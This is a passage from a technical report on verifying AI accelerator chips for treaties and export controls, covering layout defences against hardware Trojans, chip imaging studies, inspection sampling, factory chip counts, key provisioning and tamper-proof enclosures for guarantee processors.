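These studies assume an honest designer, but under a treaty the designer, the foundry and the test house might all answer to the same government. The US standards agency NIST has published a framework for such cases, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), which introduces a score for how severe a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages work together.

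The simplest defence is to use a foundry that the verifier already trusts. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible route. But a foundry that American officials trust would not reassure Chinese inspectors, and very few foundries can make a leading accelerator.

### Measuring how well a layout is defended

Designers can make a layout harder to alter by filling its gaps and guarding its important wires. Trippel and colleagues built a program called ICAS (IC Attack Surface) to measure how vulnerable a layout remains despite these defences. The user supplies a finished layout and a list of attacks to check for. ICAS measures the free space for extra gates, how well other metal covers the important wires, and how far the free space is from those wires. It then uses these measurements to count the ways someone could fit each attack into the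 layout, which should ideally be zero.

They ran ICAS on more than 60 layouts of three designs: a processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator. Some existing defences were ineffective, and the others helped but still left tens to thousands of possible ways to insert an attack. A designer could use these counts to compare two layouts of a root of trust before tape-out. A count of zero would be only limited evidence of security, because ICAS considers only additive changes and only the attacks on the user's list.

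*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise on a 7 nm process, which is much closer to those used for current accelerators. Four teams totalling 23 chip designers defended sample layouts against three security experts. The defenders had to meet every timing target and design rule, as they would on a commercial chip. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. A well-defended layout makes tampering harder, but a verifier should still check the finished chips.

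### SCARF: circuits that check other circuits

Designers can also build checkers into the chip to raise an alarm when something behaves wrongly. *SCARF* (Eslami, Ghasempouri and Pagliarini, 2024) combines two kinds of checker.

The first kind reuses work from functional verification. Engineers write assertions, which are statements about how a design should behave, such as "this count never goes down". Assertions are normally needed only in simulation, but SCARF turns suitable ones into permanent circuits.

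The other kind is an online monitor, which duplicates a group of gates and compares the copy's output with the original's. Software places the monitors in gaps in the layout, so they also take up space an attacker might have used. Since the monitors are added after logic synthesis, they should avoid the problem of synthesis software merging duplicate circuits.

SCARF measures its protection as security coverage:

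`security coverage = covered nodes ÷ all nodes`

A node, or point in the circuit, counts as covered if a wrong value there could affect a checker's output. When Eslami and colleagues tried four common assertions in 35 modules of OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, each assertion covered less than 5% of its module's nodes. Assertions chosen to suit three particular blocks averaged 38%, 46% and 86% coverage.

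They then added monitors to five blocks. The last column of the table shows how much of the timing margin the monitors used. This margin is the time between the slowest signal's arrival and the next clock tick.

| OpenTitan block | Coverage before | Coverage after | Extra area | Extra power | Timing margin used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert timer | 87.8% | 88.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
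| Analogue sensor registers | 2.5% | 19.9% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 68% |
| Flash memory registers | 1.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 97% |
| Key manager registers | 0.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Interrupt registers | 3.5% | 37.1% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 64% |

The result for the key manager, the block most like a verification feature's key store, is discouraging. The checkers used all of its timing margin and still left 89% of its nodes uncovered. Eslami and colleagues point out that low coverage matters less if the checkers protect the few critical nodes, so a designer might do better by choosing those nodes first. They also caution that high coverage does not guarantee that a checker will catch a real Trojan.

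The area and power overheads look acceptable for a block that takes up a tiny part of an accelerator. However, the figures come from a 65 nm process, on layouts that started with more than a third of their space free. They are only a rough guide to the overheads at 3 nm, where wiring rules are stricter and an accelerator may have little timing margin. A verifier would also need to be sure that the chip's owner could not suppress the alarm.

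### Splitting the work between two foundries

In split manufacturing, one foundry typically builds the transistors and the lowest wires, and another adds the upper layers of wiring. Neither has the complete layout, so an engineer at the first foundry would find it harder to work out which gates belong to a usage meter.

Eslami and colleagues name two practical obstacles to split manufacturing: finding two companies with compatible manufacturing technology and managing complicated handovers between them. They don't estimate the cost of either. At an advanced node the first obstacle may be decisive, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic chips. A second foundry would have to align its wires with TSMC's to within nanometres, and when a wafer failed, each company could blame the other. Split manufacturing also offers little protection if the two foundries cooperate, which a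 treaty verifier would have to consider if both were in the same country.

### Comparing a finished chip with its layout

Defences in the layout make tampering harder, but detecting it requires a separate check. An inspector can take a finished chip apart, photograph its circuits and compare them with the layout file.

The main public test of this method dates from 2023. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, examined four chips from four generations of manufacturing process, for which they also had the design files. They could not alter chips that already existed, so the red team altered the design files instead. For each chip it made ten changes, adding four logic cells and replacing six. The blue team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. It worked in four steps:

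1. Grind and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip, until the lowest layer, which contains the cells, is visible.
2. Take thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope and join them together.
3. Line the picture up with the layout file and cut out the image of each cell.
4. Look for logic where the layout has only filler, and compare each logic cell with another that has the same label.

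The table gives the results. A false alarm is an unaltered cell that the software flagged.

| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

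Overall, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised one false alarm for about every 6,600 cells. It found every added cell, but on the 28 nm chip it missed half of the replaced ones. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers expected clean rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

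Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. Their software locates each cell's vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It builds a clean model of each type of cell from 50 examples, then checks whether a cell fits another type better than the one on its label. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three missed at 28 nm.

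False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. The paper's text describes an improvement on three of the four chips, but its table shows improvement on only two.

The reanalysis also revealed a limit that better software cannot remove. Some cells with different functions have identical patterns of vias, so an inspector who sees only these images cannot tell them apart. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28 nm cell library, one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and none at 65 nm. Other imaging methods might distinguish them, at greater cost. A cheap precaution is to stop the design software from using those cells. A verifier could ask for this in the parts of the chip that hold the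 key and the usage total.

### From a small chip to an accelerator

The chips in these tests were far smaller than AI accelerators. The blue team examined 0.96 mm² of the 28 nm chip, while an accelerator die can measure up to 858 mm². If imaging time and false alarms scaled with area, one microscope would need more than three and a half years to image a full-size die, and the software would raise about 320,000 false alarms. Cells on a 3 nm chip are also much smaller, so the images would need finer detail and would probably take longer to capture.

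Inspectors could save time by examining only the verification feature. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, would account for about 0.04% of an H100's transistors. If it took up a similar share of the area, a microscope working at the same speed could photograph it in about half a day. But Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that a root of trust is a working part of the chip, not a decoy. The inspectors would therefore have to follow the wires from the feature to the rest of the chip.

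Pictures of the lowest layer do not show those wires properly because the wires run through the metal layers above. To check them, inspectors would have to remove and photograph the layers one at a time. The 2023 study's detection rates are for changed cells, so they do not apply to cut or moved wires.

The comparison also needs a layout that the verifier has reason to trust. Under export control, the designer can supply it. Under a treaty, the designer might supply a layout that already contains the sabotage, and the chip would still match it, so the verifier would have to compare the scanned chip with the RTL, which both sides can read and discuss. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the open research problems.

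### X-rays and electrical tests

X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle they could show all its layers without destroying it. The sharpest images come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays). Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images of a modern commercial chip with a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough to show individual connections. Researchers first had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, and it would take more than 30 million such samples to cover a full-size AI accelerator die. The institute has also developed a version for flat objects that needs no cut-out sample, and has used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm.

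Laboratory X-ray machines are more practical but resolve less detail. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial scanners typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, while the experimental machine it describes can image features of 160 nm. A resolution of 160 nm might be enough to check the relatively coarse upper layers of wiring, but not the cells.

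Every method that destroys the chip has another weakness. Inspectors do not examine the chip where it will be used, which *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) calls a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". An inspector who takes one chip apart can only infer that other chips are the same. Infrared light passes through silicon, so inspectors could use it to examine a chip on its circuit board, but Dorschel and colleagues note that its resolution is limited.

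Electrical tests leave the chip intact. A tester can measure its power use, electromagnetic emissions or wire delays and compare the results with those from a "golden" chip known to be unaltered. These tests can be quick enough for large numbers of chips, but normal manufacturing variation can hide a small change. They also fail if the supposedly golden chip has the same alteration as the rest. Inspectors could partly solve this problem by measuring a few chips electrically, then taking them apart and imaging them to confirm that they match the layout. The measurements from those chips would be the reference for all the others.

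### How many chips to inspect

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could remove the layers of a random sample of chips and scan them, oversee manufacturing, or do both. They mark these options as technically challenging. The required sample size depends on how many chips contain the alteration.

If 1% of chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are altered, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. The same arithmetic applies to finding an undeclared training run.

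These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine it, which the results at 28 nm put in doubt. If they recognise it with probability *r*, and a fraction *f* of chips are altered, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

`1 − (1 − f × r)^n`

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
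| 1% | 100% | about 300 |
| 1% | 50% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 100% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | about 6,000 |
| Any | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Inspecting more chips makes up for missed alterations only if the misses are independent. Dust falls in different places on different chips, so an inspector who misses a change because of dust on one chip may well see it on the next. But if someone has replaced a cell with another that looks the same, the inspector will miss it on every chip.

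Sampling also has to be random. If the foundry or the owner chose the chips, or knew in advance which ones the inspectors would take, they could hand over sound ones. The inspectors would need a complete list of the chips and the right to pick any of them.

A change to a mask, by contrast, appears in every chip printed from that mask, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection can recognise the change. But a mask for smaller dies may carry several copies of the design, and only one copy might be altered. If one of four copies were altered, a quarter of the chips would contain the change, and a sample of 11 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

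Altering only 1% of chips would require another method, such as a second mask used for a few wafers or a swap after manufacture. The alteration would be harder to find but would achieve less, because the meters on the other 99% would still work. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, though, the 1,000 altered chips could do enough unreported work in a year to train many useful models.

It makes sense to guard against an altered mask by examining a few chips as thoroughly as possible, including the wiring. Guarding against a few altered chips requires hundreds of samples, so inspectors can realistically check only a small part of each. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would take about five months to image an area the size of Caliptra on 300 chips, and more than 1,000 years to image 300 full-size dies. Inspectors would also destroy every chip they sampled. At an assumed price of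 $30,000 per accelerator, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million and one of 3,000 $90 million.

### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors can draw a random sample only if they know how many chips exist, and the best place to count them is where they are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, explains why this is feasible: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators use. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers.

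One comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements found that six include tracking chip production and three include inspections of chip factories. In the regime it considers, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Any factory where tracking was impossible would have to stop making such chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats monitoring fabrication plants as one way to establish chips' initial locations, and favours following the chips over searching for hidden data centres.

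Inspectors would have to count rejected dies as well as wafers, and make sure the factory destroyed the rejects, because some dies on every wafer fail and a factory could overstate how many. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size. Suppose a factory processed 10,000 wafers and declared that 60% of the dies worked. It would report 360,000 chips. If 70% actually worked, it would have made 420,000, and 60,000 could leave the factory unrecorded. Records from packaging plants and memory makers would help check the count, since an accelerator needs both packaging and memory to work.

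A count at the factory also misses chips made before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Anyone setting up a new registry would have to find those chips by other means, such as declarations and inspections.

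Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips, now or in the coming years, because the work is too complex and the plant too large. This would become less certain if AI developers learned to do dangerous work with fewer or simpler chips, since a factory for older technology is easier to build and hide.

The concentration of production at TSMC makes a count easier to organise, but it also makes the count depend heavily on one company and one place. TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a treaty between the United States and China would need cooperation from Taiwan's government, which would be outside the agreement. The treaty would also have to cover foundries in China. Foundries guard their manufacturing recipes, so they would probably resist inspections inside their factories. Counting finished wafers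 and dies as they leave would reveal much less about those recipes than watching production, but it would not show whether the verification feature inside each chip was intact.

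## Test, keys and packaging: giving each chip an identity and a protected enclosure

Dies made from the same masks leave the foundry with identical circuits and blank fuses. They become separate products during testing and packaging, when engineers find each die's faulty parts, set its permanent options, disable its test connections and give it a secret key. A signed location reply or usage report is evidence about a particular chip only if nothing else holds the same key and the verifier knows which chip the key belongs to.

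### Wafer test and fuses

A wafer tester lowers fine needles onto a die's contacts, supplies power and runs test patterns through the scan chains. Software records each die's position on the wafer and whether it passed. The maker also uses the results to identify faulty cores to disable. The full design behind Nvidia's H100 has 144 main processing units. The version for Nvidia's own server boards uses 132, and the original plug-in card uses 114.

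The tester writes these choices into fuses, along with corrections for the chip's voltage and temperature sensors. Many makers also burn in the die's lot number, wafer number and position on the wafer, which together identify it uniquely. Any device that knows this identifier can repeat it, so a chip that has to prove its identity over a network also needs a secret.

### The A800: one design, two limits

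Makers can also restrict a product to satisfy the law. In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 accelerator to China, and by November Nvidia had a replacement, the A800. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the US rules set a threshold of 600 GB/s for the links between chips, which is the speed of the A100's NVLink connections. Nvidia's datasheet lists 400 GB/s for the A800.

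Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, says this is the only difference between the two chips. *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* in Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese site MyDrivers, put the A800's computing speed about 30% below the A100's. Lenovo's guide is probably more reliable, since Lenovo had to specify servers that used the chips.

It is less clear how Nvidia imposed the limit. A spokesperson quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* said the hardware "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. That suggests something more permanent than a driver setting, which could be blown fuses, links left unconnected in the package, or firmware that only Nvidia can sign. Nvidia does not seem to have said which. HotHardware guessed that it was something like LHR, the limiter Nvidia put on gaming cards in 2021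 to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency. LHR would be a poor precedent, because Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled it on one model, and miners later got around it on others.

Two details suggest that Nvidia made the change at test or packaging. An A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, so the A800's 400 GB/s equals the bandwidth of eight. The schedule also left little time for new masks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reproduces Nvidia's statement to Reuters that the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in October, that quarter ended only about two months after the government's notice, barely enough time for one fabrication run. This evidence is circumstantial, since Nvidia may have prepared in advance.

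A maker can probably turn a finished design into a more restricted product within weeks, but only by reducing what the chip can do. Fuses can't add a secure usage meter to a die that has no circuit for one. Restrictions could still be useful under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on link speed as especially promising. It gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else, so they could answer users' questions but not contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

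A chipmaker can't adjust a permanent limit when the law changes. In October 2023 the US government dropped link speed as a criterion, and the A800 then needed a licence too.

### Closing the test port

During testing, engineers can stop the chip's processors, read its flip-flops and load its memory through a small port, usually one that follows the JTAG standard. An owner with the same access might be able to read the signing key or change a usage total, so before shipping the chip, the maker burns fuses that disable the port or restrict what it can access.

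OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, controls test and debugging access through a series of life-cycle states held in one-time-writable memory. A new chip starts in a raw state, passes through test states in which engineers have access, and ends in a production state with debugging switched off, and it can't return to an earlier state.

Repairs complicate this because a maker that gets a faulty chip back wants to find out what went wrong. OpenTitan therefore includes a return state that reopens debugging for anyone with the right secret token, after erasing the chip's flash memory. It also has a production state from which a chip can never enter the return state. For a verification feature, the choice between these options depends on who would hold the tokens. The vendor could probably keep them under export control, but inspectors under a treaty might prefer chips that nobody can reopen,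 even if that makes faults harder to investigate.

### Putting a key in each chip

A secure computer at the test site can generate a private key and send it to the chip, which stores it in fuses. The chip can instead generate its own key pair, from its random-number source or a physical unclonable function, and release only the public key. In both cases, the maker then signs a certificate that links the public key to a model and serial number.

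A key generated outside the chip exists in two places, at least briefly, and someone may copy it on its way to the chip. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on leaked documents, that British and American intelligence agencies had stolen large numbers of SIM-card keys by targeting Gemalto, a leading manufacturer of the cards. Gemalto said an intrusion had probably happened but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys.

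A chip that generates its own key avoids this risk, but the key is only as good as the chip's random-number source. If a weak source gives each of *n* chips one of 2^*b* equally likely keys, the expected number of pairs with the same key is about:

`n² ÷ (2 × 2^b)`

If each key is generated from only 32 bits of real randomness, a batch of 100,000 chips would contain about one pair with matching keys, and a batch of a million would contain more than 100. With 256 bits, a match is practically impossible. A tester that checks one chip at a time would probably miss the lack of randomness, so the maker has to compare public keys across the whole batch.

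Caliptra, the other open-source root of trust described earlier, lets an owner burn extra random bits into the chip after delivery. A thief who copied the factory secret still can't work out the keys that depend on those bits. This protects the owner from a leak at the factory, but it gives much less protection to a verifier that distrusts the owner.

The verifier also has to trust whoever signs the certificates. CENSUS, a security company, tested attestation on H100s in Google's cloud. The main functions worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify the firmware they relied on, and the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. Concentrating trust this way is tolerable when a US agency relies on a US company. For treaties, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that every party that monitors manufacturing should publish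 its own table of public keys, so that third parties can check that the tables agree.

### What goes wrong when a key is copied or misrecorded

A table of keys is also the core of the chip registry that location checks need. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include usage reporting.

One accelerator may contain several dies, each with its own number, and workers mount it on a board that goes into a server. Technicians can later move it to another board during a repair. The registry has to record each of these steps, or an inspector who reads the label on a server may look up the wrong key.

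| Fault | What the verifier sees | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies a chip's private key | Valid, fast replies from the copy | The real chip can be anywhere |
| The registry swaps two chips' keys | Each chip appears where the other should be | False suspicion, or a move recorded against the wrong owner |
| The registry omits a chip | Nothing | Nobody checks where the chip is |
| The registry lists a chip that the factory scrapped | No reply | A search for a chip that no longer exists |
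| Someone registers a key that belongs to no chip | Valid replies from some other device | A false entry can hide the absence of a real chip |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the private key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks. A verifier might notice a copied key if the copy and the original replied from distant places, but would get no such clue if a smuggled chip stayed off the network.

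The damage also depends on where the key leaked. An attacker who extracts a key from one chip can impersonate only that chip, while a thief who copies a test site's key database can impersonate every chip listed in it. The maker can't easily replace the stolen keys, because they are stored in fuses on the chips.

Clerical errors matter because there are so many chips. If 0.1% of the entries for the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were wrong, investigators would have some 20,000 false leads, and could easily miss a real diversion among them.

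Maarten Bron of the test-equipment maker Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory make another processor appear to be that chip. A registry should therefore record when a chip is retired and reject its key from then on.

### Infineon's secure room

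Protecting keys at a test site makes chips more expensive. Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering about a 2020 analysis of what building in location tracking would require. Infineon would have done the final programming and testing in isolated, secure rooms at a subcontractor's factory, which Wood said would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The rooms and machines cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to commit to a minimum quantity and pay for full use of the capacity.

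Infineon chose a cheaper method. At its own factory, it puts a cryptographic key into each chip to protect it on its way through the supply chain. The customer must obtain a certificate token online before it can take over the chip's root of trust. The chip then goes through what Wood calls an "entrance exam", which checks its permanent memory for anything that should not be there. After that, the customer can load its own keys and policies.

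The extra $3 is 150% of the price of the $2 microcontroller, but a tiny fraction of the price of an accelerator. Viperatech's retail listing, *NVIDIA A800 Enterprise 80GB PCIe*, gives a price of $22,400, of which $3 is about 0.013%. A secure room would certainly add more than $3 to the cost of an accelerator, because testing one takes longer and needs more expensive machines. But the extra cost could be almost 75 times as high and still be only 1% of the price. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre customers would accept an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and about 5% if regulations required it. The cost argument against a secure room is therefore much weaker for accelerators than for the microcontroller.

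The origin key shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody tampered with it before delivery, which is a different problem from location verification. The customer then takes control, as with OpenTitan's ownership transfer. A location-verification scheme would have to let the owner load its own keys without replacing the key the verifier relies on.

### A processor beside the accelerator

During packaging and server assembly, makers can also add hardware that is not in the accelerator's own design. The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which would put a guarantee processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that supports the idea, argues that purely cryptographic proofs about AI workloads still take far too much computation.

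In the fullest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer it can read. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box, because the evidence comes from the traffic rather than the accelerator's own reports. The guarantee processor could also read the accelerator's memory, performance counters and power use, and compare them with the traffic. Ideally, it would be fast enough to spot-check calculations by repeating the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

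The processor could answer location challenges, but its main advantage is in reporting usage across a cluster. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a system of receipts:

1. Each guarantee processor tracks how much computation went into a result.
2. When the accelerator sends the result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed receipt.
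3. The next processor adds its own accelerator's work to the total.
4. At the end, the receipts give the computation behind the finished model.

If two chips each did 4 × 10^20 operations and a third combined their results with another 2 × 10^20, the final receipt would show 10^21. The processor could then report that the total was below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure. Such receipts would largely solve the problem that separate monthly totals don't show which chips worked together. But the software has to count shared results only once, which Petrie and colleagues expect to be a significant engineering challenge.

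### What monitoring would cost

Receipts are useful only if nobody can alter the data on the way between enclosures, so the guarantee processors would encrypt and authenticate it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second:

`share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)`

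| Connection on an H100 | Data per second | Equivalent share of computing capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

These figures are rough estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits would probably do better. Encryption has since come to look like less of an obstacle. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. But that system was built to protect customers' data, and it would not by itself let an outside verifier control the keys or count operations. The overhead of inspecting the traffic, as opposed to encrypting it, is still unknown.

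The table also shows why the processor's position matters. Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising part for outside developers to modify. It handles far less data than the memory does, and data-centre operators can already replace it. But the NVLink traffic between accelerators in the same server doesn't pass through it. The controller could read the accelerators' memory over PCIe, although a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

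### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, much like a seal on nuclear material. A tamper-responding enclosure immediately erases the signing key if its sensor readings change. The sensors might measure the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the walls or how radio waves reflect inside the enclosure, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. The enclosure can also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing many tiny fuses on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

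For verification, the enclosure only needs to erase the key when someone opens it. The accelerator could still compute, but it could no longer sign location replies or usage reports, and the missing replies and reports would prompt an investigation. Destroying the accelerator as well is useful only for preventing misuse, and it makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them annually, worth over $2 million at the A800's retail price.

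Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips than for the small security modules that use such enclosures today. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that an H100-sized die producing 700 watts behind 2 cm of copper would run about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the copper. Copper 2 mm thick would reduce the difference to about 4 °C but leave less room for sensors. Other options are to let air in through metal foam that blocks tools, or to seal a liquid cooling loop inside and pass its heat through the wall.

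Larger enclosures are easier to design, because they need not fit closely around a particular chip, but they make repairs harder. At the 0.45% annual failure rate of the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, the chance that at least one accelerator fails within four years is:

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in four years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 13% |
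| 72 | 73% |

An operator could install spares inside the enclosure and leave failed chips in place. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. An attacker who breaks into a large enclosure also gets more accelerators.

Nobody has shown that an enclosure can keep out a determined government. The best existing products hold the top rating, level 4, under the US standard FIPS 140, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Most of these products protect small cryptographic modules, but HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about a business partner, describes a whole server with that rating. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought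 states probably could, at an unknown cost per device.

The effort needed to open an enclosure unnoticed may decide whether the idea works. If it took a specialist laboratory several weeks per enclosure, hiding a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would be impractical even though no single enclosure was secure. Ansari argues for judging such hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than by whether tampering is impossible. This standard is more realistic for a treaty with regular inspections, but it would not help find a smuggled chip that no inspector ever sees again.

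### Prototypes

Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. It cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures power use in fine detail, but an interlock would monitor much more than that.

Companies have concentrated on the enclosure. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas proposed tamper protection for high-value computing hardware and described it as suitable for immediate deployment. Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies locally. In all these cases, the developers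 are describing their own work. No public prototype from 2026 appears to combine an enclosure with a guarantee processor that monitors all of a leading accelerator's traffic.

### In the die or added later

| Where the guarantee processor goes | Advantages | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the accelerator die | Every die from the masks includes it; its signals are hard to reach | Needs the chip's designer; hard for outsiders to audit; can't help existing chips |
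| In the package, as a separate die | Can have an open design of its own and serve several accelerators | The packaging company could omit or replace it |
| On the board or in the server | Outside developers could build it; may fit existing accelerators | Easier to disconnect; sees less of the traffic |

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues preferred to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip, mainly because rival countries could inspect a small, open processor more easily than one built into a secret accelerator design. They said the main weakness of this approach is that someone could divert accelerators before anyone adds the guarantee processor. One remedy is to pair the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator won't run without the guarantee processor. However, the accelerator's designer would have to build in that check, so an outside developer could no longer add the system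 alone.

Packaging adds the risk that someone substitutes a different die. A survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the threats to trusted hardware, and concludes that no single way of checking design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For a guarantee processor, inspectors would have to check both the die's design and which die went into the package. Petrie and Aarne suggest a vote among three processors from different manufacturers, which would make one bad die less dangerous but add parts that could fail.

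Adding hardware after a chip is made is faster than building it into the die. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of FlexHEG could be ready to retrofit in less than two years, while Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years if integration is straightforward. For a processor in the die, they estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

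A retrofit therefore makes more sense for a treaty that has to cover existing chips, provided that inspectors can visit the data centres and check that the hardware is still attached. For export control, protection inside the die is worth the longer wait, because a smuggler can take a server apart in private. A well-guarded key for location checks is also more urgent for export control than a full guarantee processor.

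Rivals that can't agree on a processor to trust could monitor the data centre's cables instead. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that record hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Passive optical splitters would let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only these hashes. The verifier could later pick some of them and require the operator to reproduce the work behind them. The design needs no changes to the accelerators, but nobody has built it, and it depends on physical monitoring to rule out hidden connections. It doesn't identify individual chips, so it couldn't locate one that had been removed from the data centre.

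## Firmware and chips already in use: what can be added without new silicon

A chip's circuits are fixed once it leaves the factory, but its maker can still change the firmware, and other companies can write software that uses its existing functions. On recent Nvidia GPUs, that is enough for a basic location check. A usage report that a suspicious verifier could rely on is harder, because the chip would have to sign its own usage counts, and only Nvidia can supply the firmware for that.

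### From a fused key to an attestation report

Nvidia's GPUs can sign attestations because of confidential computing, a mode that lets customers run private work on a rented machine without its owner being able to read their data. Nvidia introduced the mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, Nvidia's open-source driver code, and messages they intercepted between the driver and an H100. The chain works roughly as follows:

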